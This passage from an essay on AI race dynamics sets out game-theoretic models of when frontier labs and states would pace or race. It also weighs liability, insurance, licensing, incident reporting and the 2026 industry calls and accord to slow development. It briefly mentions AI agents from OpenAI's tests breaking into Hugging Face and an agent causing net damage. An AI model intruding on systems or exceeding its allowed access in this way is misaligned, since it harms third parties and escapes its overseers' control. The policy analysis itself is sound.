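Racing may be very dangerous even when the hazard rate is too low for firms to prefer pacing. At a rate of 0.05, two racing firms have a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. They would reject even an enforceable agreement to pace, because in the model they value the extra growth more than the safety and ignore other people's losses. Protecting other people would require an outside rule.

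Firms can also start being cautious too late. Once they are past the threshold, they have to pause completely, and they remain in danger until safety catches up. At a hazard rate of 0.10, the firms in the example would accept a pause of up to about eight months. After both have raced for about a year, safety would need longer than those eight months to catch up, so both would rather keep racing.

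### What unreliability changes

In this model, unreliable AI favours pacing in two ways. If customers pay little for capability they can't count on, α is lower. Alarming failures may also convince firms that λ is higher than they thought.

Making AI safer can therefore have opposite effects, depending on whether it lowers the hazard rate or speeds up safety progress. Suppose the firms are pacing at a hazard rate of 0.10, and engineers halve the danger of systems above the threshold. At the new rate of 0.05, racing is the only equilibrium, so the chance of disaster within ten years rises from zero to 39%. If researchers instead speed up safety progress, raising g from 0.6 to 0.8, the cutoff for pacing falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and pacing becomes possible even at a hazard rate of 0.05.

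The model leaves out some of the most important uncertainties about delay. Safety in the model advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, but real safety researchers may learn more from advanced systems, or lose staff and computing power to a race. The model also has only two firms, and both know the hazard rate, whereas real developers' estimates of it differ by large factors.

### Hidden progress

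Pacing is harder when firms can't see each other's internal models. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A firm can then race in secret until it releases its first faster model, so its rival can respond only after the firm has built a lead.

With the numbers above, pacing can survive a lag of up to about two years at a hazard rate of 0.09, five years at 0.10 and ten years at 0.11. From 0.12 upwards, it can survive any lag, because racing is too dangerous for a firm even if no rival responds. With any lag, racing together is also an equilibrium at every hazard rate.

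These lags are long only because events in the example happen slowly. If everything happened ten times as fast, the five-year limit would be six months. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos widely for 105 days before the public got a model of its class, so a lag of realistic length could matter if AI development is fast enough.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. This seems to conflict with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that information about a close rival can make a race more dangerous. In their model, though, each side chooses its safety level once and can't respond if the other speeds up. Openness is more useful when companies can respond to what they learn and are already trying to pace their development.

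### Three labs that can't answer each other

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives less reason for optimism about voluntary restraint. It models three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

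Slowing down gives safety research more time, but leaves people exposed to dangerous systems for longer. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early finish improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the minimum is about 8.3% a month. If a single rule set the same pace for every lab, their joint interest would favour another month whenever it cut the hazard by just 0.25%. The prize would go to one of them anyway, and together they would count all of the danger.

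| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace | varies by lab | 57% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Finishing early no longer helps to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

When one lab slows down, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. Its slowdown achieves 27% of the risk reduction that would result if every lab had to keep to the same pace. The lab is also constantly tempted to speed up again.

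Voluntary pacing can succeed in Fudenberg and Koh's model but fails in this one, largely because the labs here choose a pace once and can't punish a rival that breaks a promise. Real companies are somewhere between the two cases, since they can respond to one another, but only after they find out what the others have done and retrain their own AI systems.

The percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and κ is set so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 4%, so the advantage of coordination doesn't depend on the most pessimistic estimate. Coordination helps only if safety research makes progress. If it made none, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow the labs.

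If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would also slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its research added. But real labs publish late and keep some findings private. Immediate publication would also help foreign rivals, which the calculation leaves out, and could help people misuse AI.

### When two states would agree to stop

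Governments could make a common rule binding, but they compete too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both sides. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

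**C ≥ (W ÷ q) × (1 − e^(−q/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1**

Here C is the cost of a catastrophe compared with the benefit of winning safely, W is the advantage of winning over losing, q is the 15% risk, σ is the uncertainty about who will win, and e is 2.718. For two equal states with everything at stake (W = 1) and little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formula produces three ranges:

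- If C is below 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Greater uncertainty about the winner makes a moratorium easier, because racing is less likely to benefit the racer. If σ is 0.2, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Reducing W to 0.7 has a similar effect.

A large lead makes a moratorium harder to achieve. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both paused. That state would have little to gain by racing, but the trailing state will join a pause only if C is at least 3.6. If C is 2, the leader pauses even though its rival races. Stafford and colleagues describe a capable laggard that takes a gamble similar to the rival's.

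A moratorium may be harder to achieve than the formula suggests, even though extinction would surely be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Governments have to believe that the risk is substantial. If they put it at 5% instead of 15%, the lower threshold rises to 2.9. They also need to know whether the rival has really paused, a problem that Roussel and colleagues mention but do not model.

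They argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. This evidence is weak, because polls measure the public's worry rather than a government's estimate of C, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of them also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. This is a reason to check the assumptions about public and official opinion, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

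### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm whose cost would otherwise fall on others. In the earlier example, an agent earns $10 million and does $30 million of damage. If the owner had to pay for more than a third of that damage, it would lose money, so it would have a reason to wait or to fix the agent.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was negligent. The directive covers harm to people, their personal property and their data, but not a company's business losses. It would therefore have given Hugging Face no claim over the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

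Compulsory insurance helps when the damage is more than a company could pay, because the insurer covers what the company can't. It also gives the company a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. If a system has a 1% annual chance of causing $100 million of damage, its insurance has to cost at least $1 million a year on average. A safeguard that halves the risk should save the company about $500,000 a year, provided the insurer can verify that it works.

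California already requires $5 million of coverage from companies that test self-driving cars. American nuclear operators must each buy about $500 million of private insurance per site, and after a serious accident they all pay into a shared fund worth around $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety.

Insurance works best for accidents that happen often enough for insurers to estimate their cost. Insurers have good records of car crashes, but none of a misaligned AI taking over a company's research. An insurer that underestimates the cost of such an accident would make a dangerous project look cheap. The nuclear law also limits what operators must pay in total, so other people still bear part of the cost of the worst accidents.

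### Licences, incident reports and transparency

A licence can prevent harm that nobody could pay for afterwards. Like California's permits for driverless cars, it also makes finishing early less valuable.

The United States has no comparable licence for frontier models, but the federal government came close to requiring one in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Officials acted because of the models' capabilities, not their unreliability.

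These restrictions followed few public rules. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes smaller labs' objections to a later, unpublished government framework. A secret standard can stop a release, but it gives companies little guidance about which precautions to develop. It may also favour large companies that have regular contact with officials.

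Incident reporting works more indirectly, by showing regulators and customers which companies have had failures and giving everyone a better estimate of the hazard rate. Self-driving companies already have to report serious crashes to the federal road-safety regulator. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that only exposes data may fall outside it.

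Reporting also depends on the company noticing the failure. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A duty to report would not have helped during those days, but better monitoring might have.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. The summaries could shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if they show how quickly a company is progressing and rivals have some way to learn what the state knows. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the sponsors of three state laws, calls recent incidents a "warning shot", which suggests that visible failures have strengthened support for such rules.

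### The industry's call to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Almost 1,400 people have signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

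The statement didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be safer if they all slowed down, but any company that slowed down alone would lose.

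Fudenberg and Koh's middle region may be a better description. If pacing is possible whenever companies expect it of one another, a public statement can help without binding anyone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. But signing requires little of employees, who can sincerely support a slowdown while their companies continue to race.

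The companies' leaders went further in September. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In the models, that promise matters more than his general agreement, because such evaluators could discover a developer secretly trying to speed up.

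### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned;
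2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the company's board.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or require a particular testing method, so one company's audit may be much stricter than another's.

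The accord also leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes, so *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that it won't slow the race. The accord's audits might still make companies spend more on safety. In the paper's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the labs respond by racing faster. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4%.

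Fudenberg and Koh's model is more hopeful, because companies that can watch one another may pace themselves without a speed limit. For that to happen, the accord would have to produce information that rivals can see and trust, but it does not require companies to publish their audits.

Anthropic then slowed down without an incident forcing it to, which is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses after the summer's attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller internal research continued, so the postponement will probably delay progress by less than it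 delays the training run.

Amodei's second essay, published the same day, proposes federal laws that would do more than the accord. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. UA.News adds that companies would have to assess a model before training, internal use, and release. A regulator could ban a release that was too dangerous.

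The speed limit would apply to internal use, which customers can't restrain. According to a longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve its successors, with limited exceptions for safety work. If four such models appeared in a year, the waits would total eight to twelve months. The waits would slow progress less if older models could do most of the same research.

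OpenAI responded by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving to the next level. These limits resemble the rising threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they require a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggested using how well a model predicts text, though its chief scientist acknowledged that labs calculate this differently. OpenAI also did not specify what the government should do if a company broke the rules.

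### The critics' case

Some critics think the leading companies want rules mainly to keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. An expensive audit is easier to afford for a company that has just raised $81 billion than for a startup, and Amodei leaves it to regulators to decide which models the law should cover. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public and much of society is wary of the industry.

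The commercial motive and the danger can both be real. A useful test of a proposed law is whether it restricts the leading companies more than anyone else. Amodei says such a law should apply only to companies whose models are the most capable or close to it, which would meet the test if regulators set the capability threshold high enough.

Slowing down may also save the labs money, because each new generation of models costs far more to train. If so, the companies are presenting a saving as a sacrifice. Investors did not seem alarmed when Anthropic announced the delay, as its shares rose 16% that day, although other good news about the shares came out the same day. If slowing down costs companies less than they feared, they can sustain it more easily, whatever their motives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with the call for a slowdown, but his company earns more when labs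 build more.

An agreement among competitors to slow down could also break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid this problem and, unlike a private agreement, would bind companies that refused to join.

The objection about China is the most serious, because an American law would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from American models and methods, so they would lose some of that help if American progress slowed. The article concludes that limiting American labs' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back public releases would probably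 preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer recent models to copy.

This weakens the claim that any American slowdown would let China win. But delaying releases, the policy that best protects the American lead, widens the gap between internal and public models without slowing internal development. A slowdown that reduced the risk from internal models would shrink the lead more, and a long one would eventually need China's agreement.

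### Conditions for and against caution

In the table, caution means slower development or more limited use. The conditions come from the formal models and from companies' behaviour after failures.

| Condition | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster is more likely once capability passes the safety threshold | towards caution | the avoided risk outweighs the lost growth |
| Safety research advances faster | towards caution | companies give up less growth by keeping to the threshold |
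| Extra capability earns more profit | away from caution | slowing down costs more |
| Capability is already far past the threshold | away from caution | the necessary pause is too long |
| Rivals can see and answer one another's internal progress | towards caution | a company gains less by racing in secret |
| Rivals can see that they are close but can't respond later | away from caution | each cuts safety to get ahead |
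| More companies compete for one prize | usually away from caution | each has more rivals to beat and bears less of the shared risk |
| The deployer pays for the harm it causes | towards caution | a harmful product is less profitable |
| A regulator can withdraw permission | towards caution | finishing early no longer guarantees a market |
| Companies or customers can't easily stop using a harmful system | towards caution | a mistake lasts longer |
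| Researchers learn little during a delay | away from caution | waiting only postpones or prolongs the danger |
| Careless deployers take over the work that careful ones refuse | away from caution by one company alone | the same work continues with less supervision |
| AI replaces something more dangerous | away from caution | each delayed use leaves the greater danger in place |
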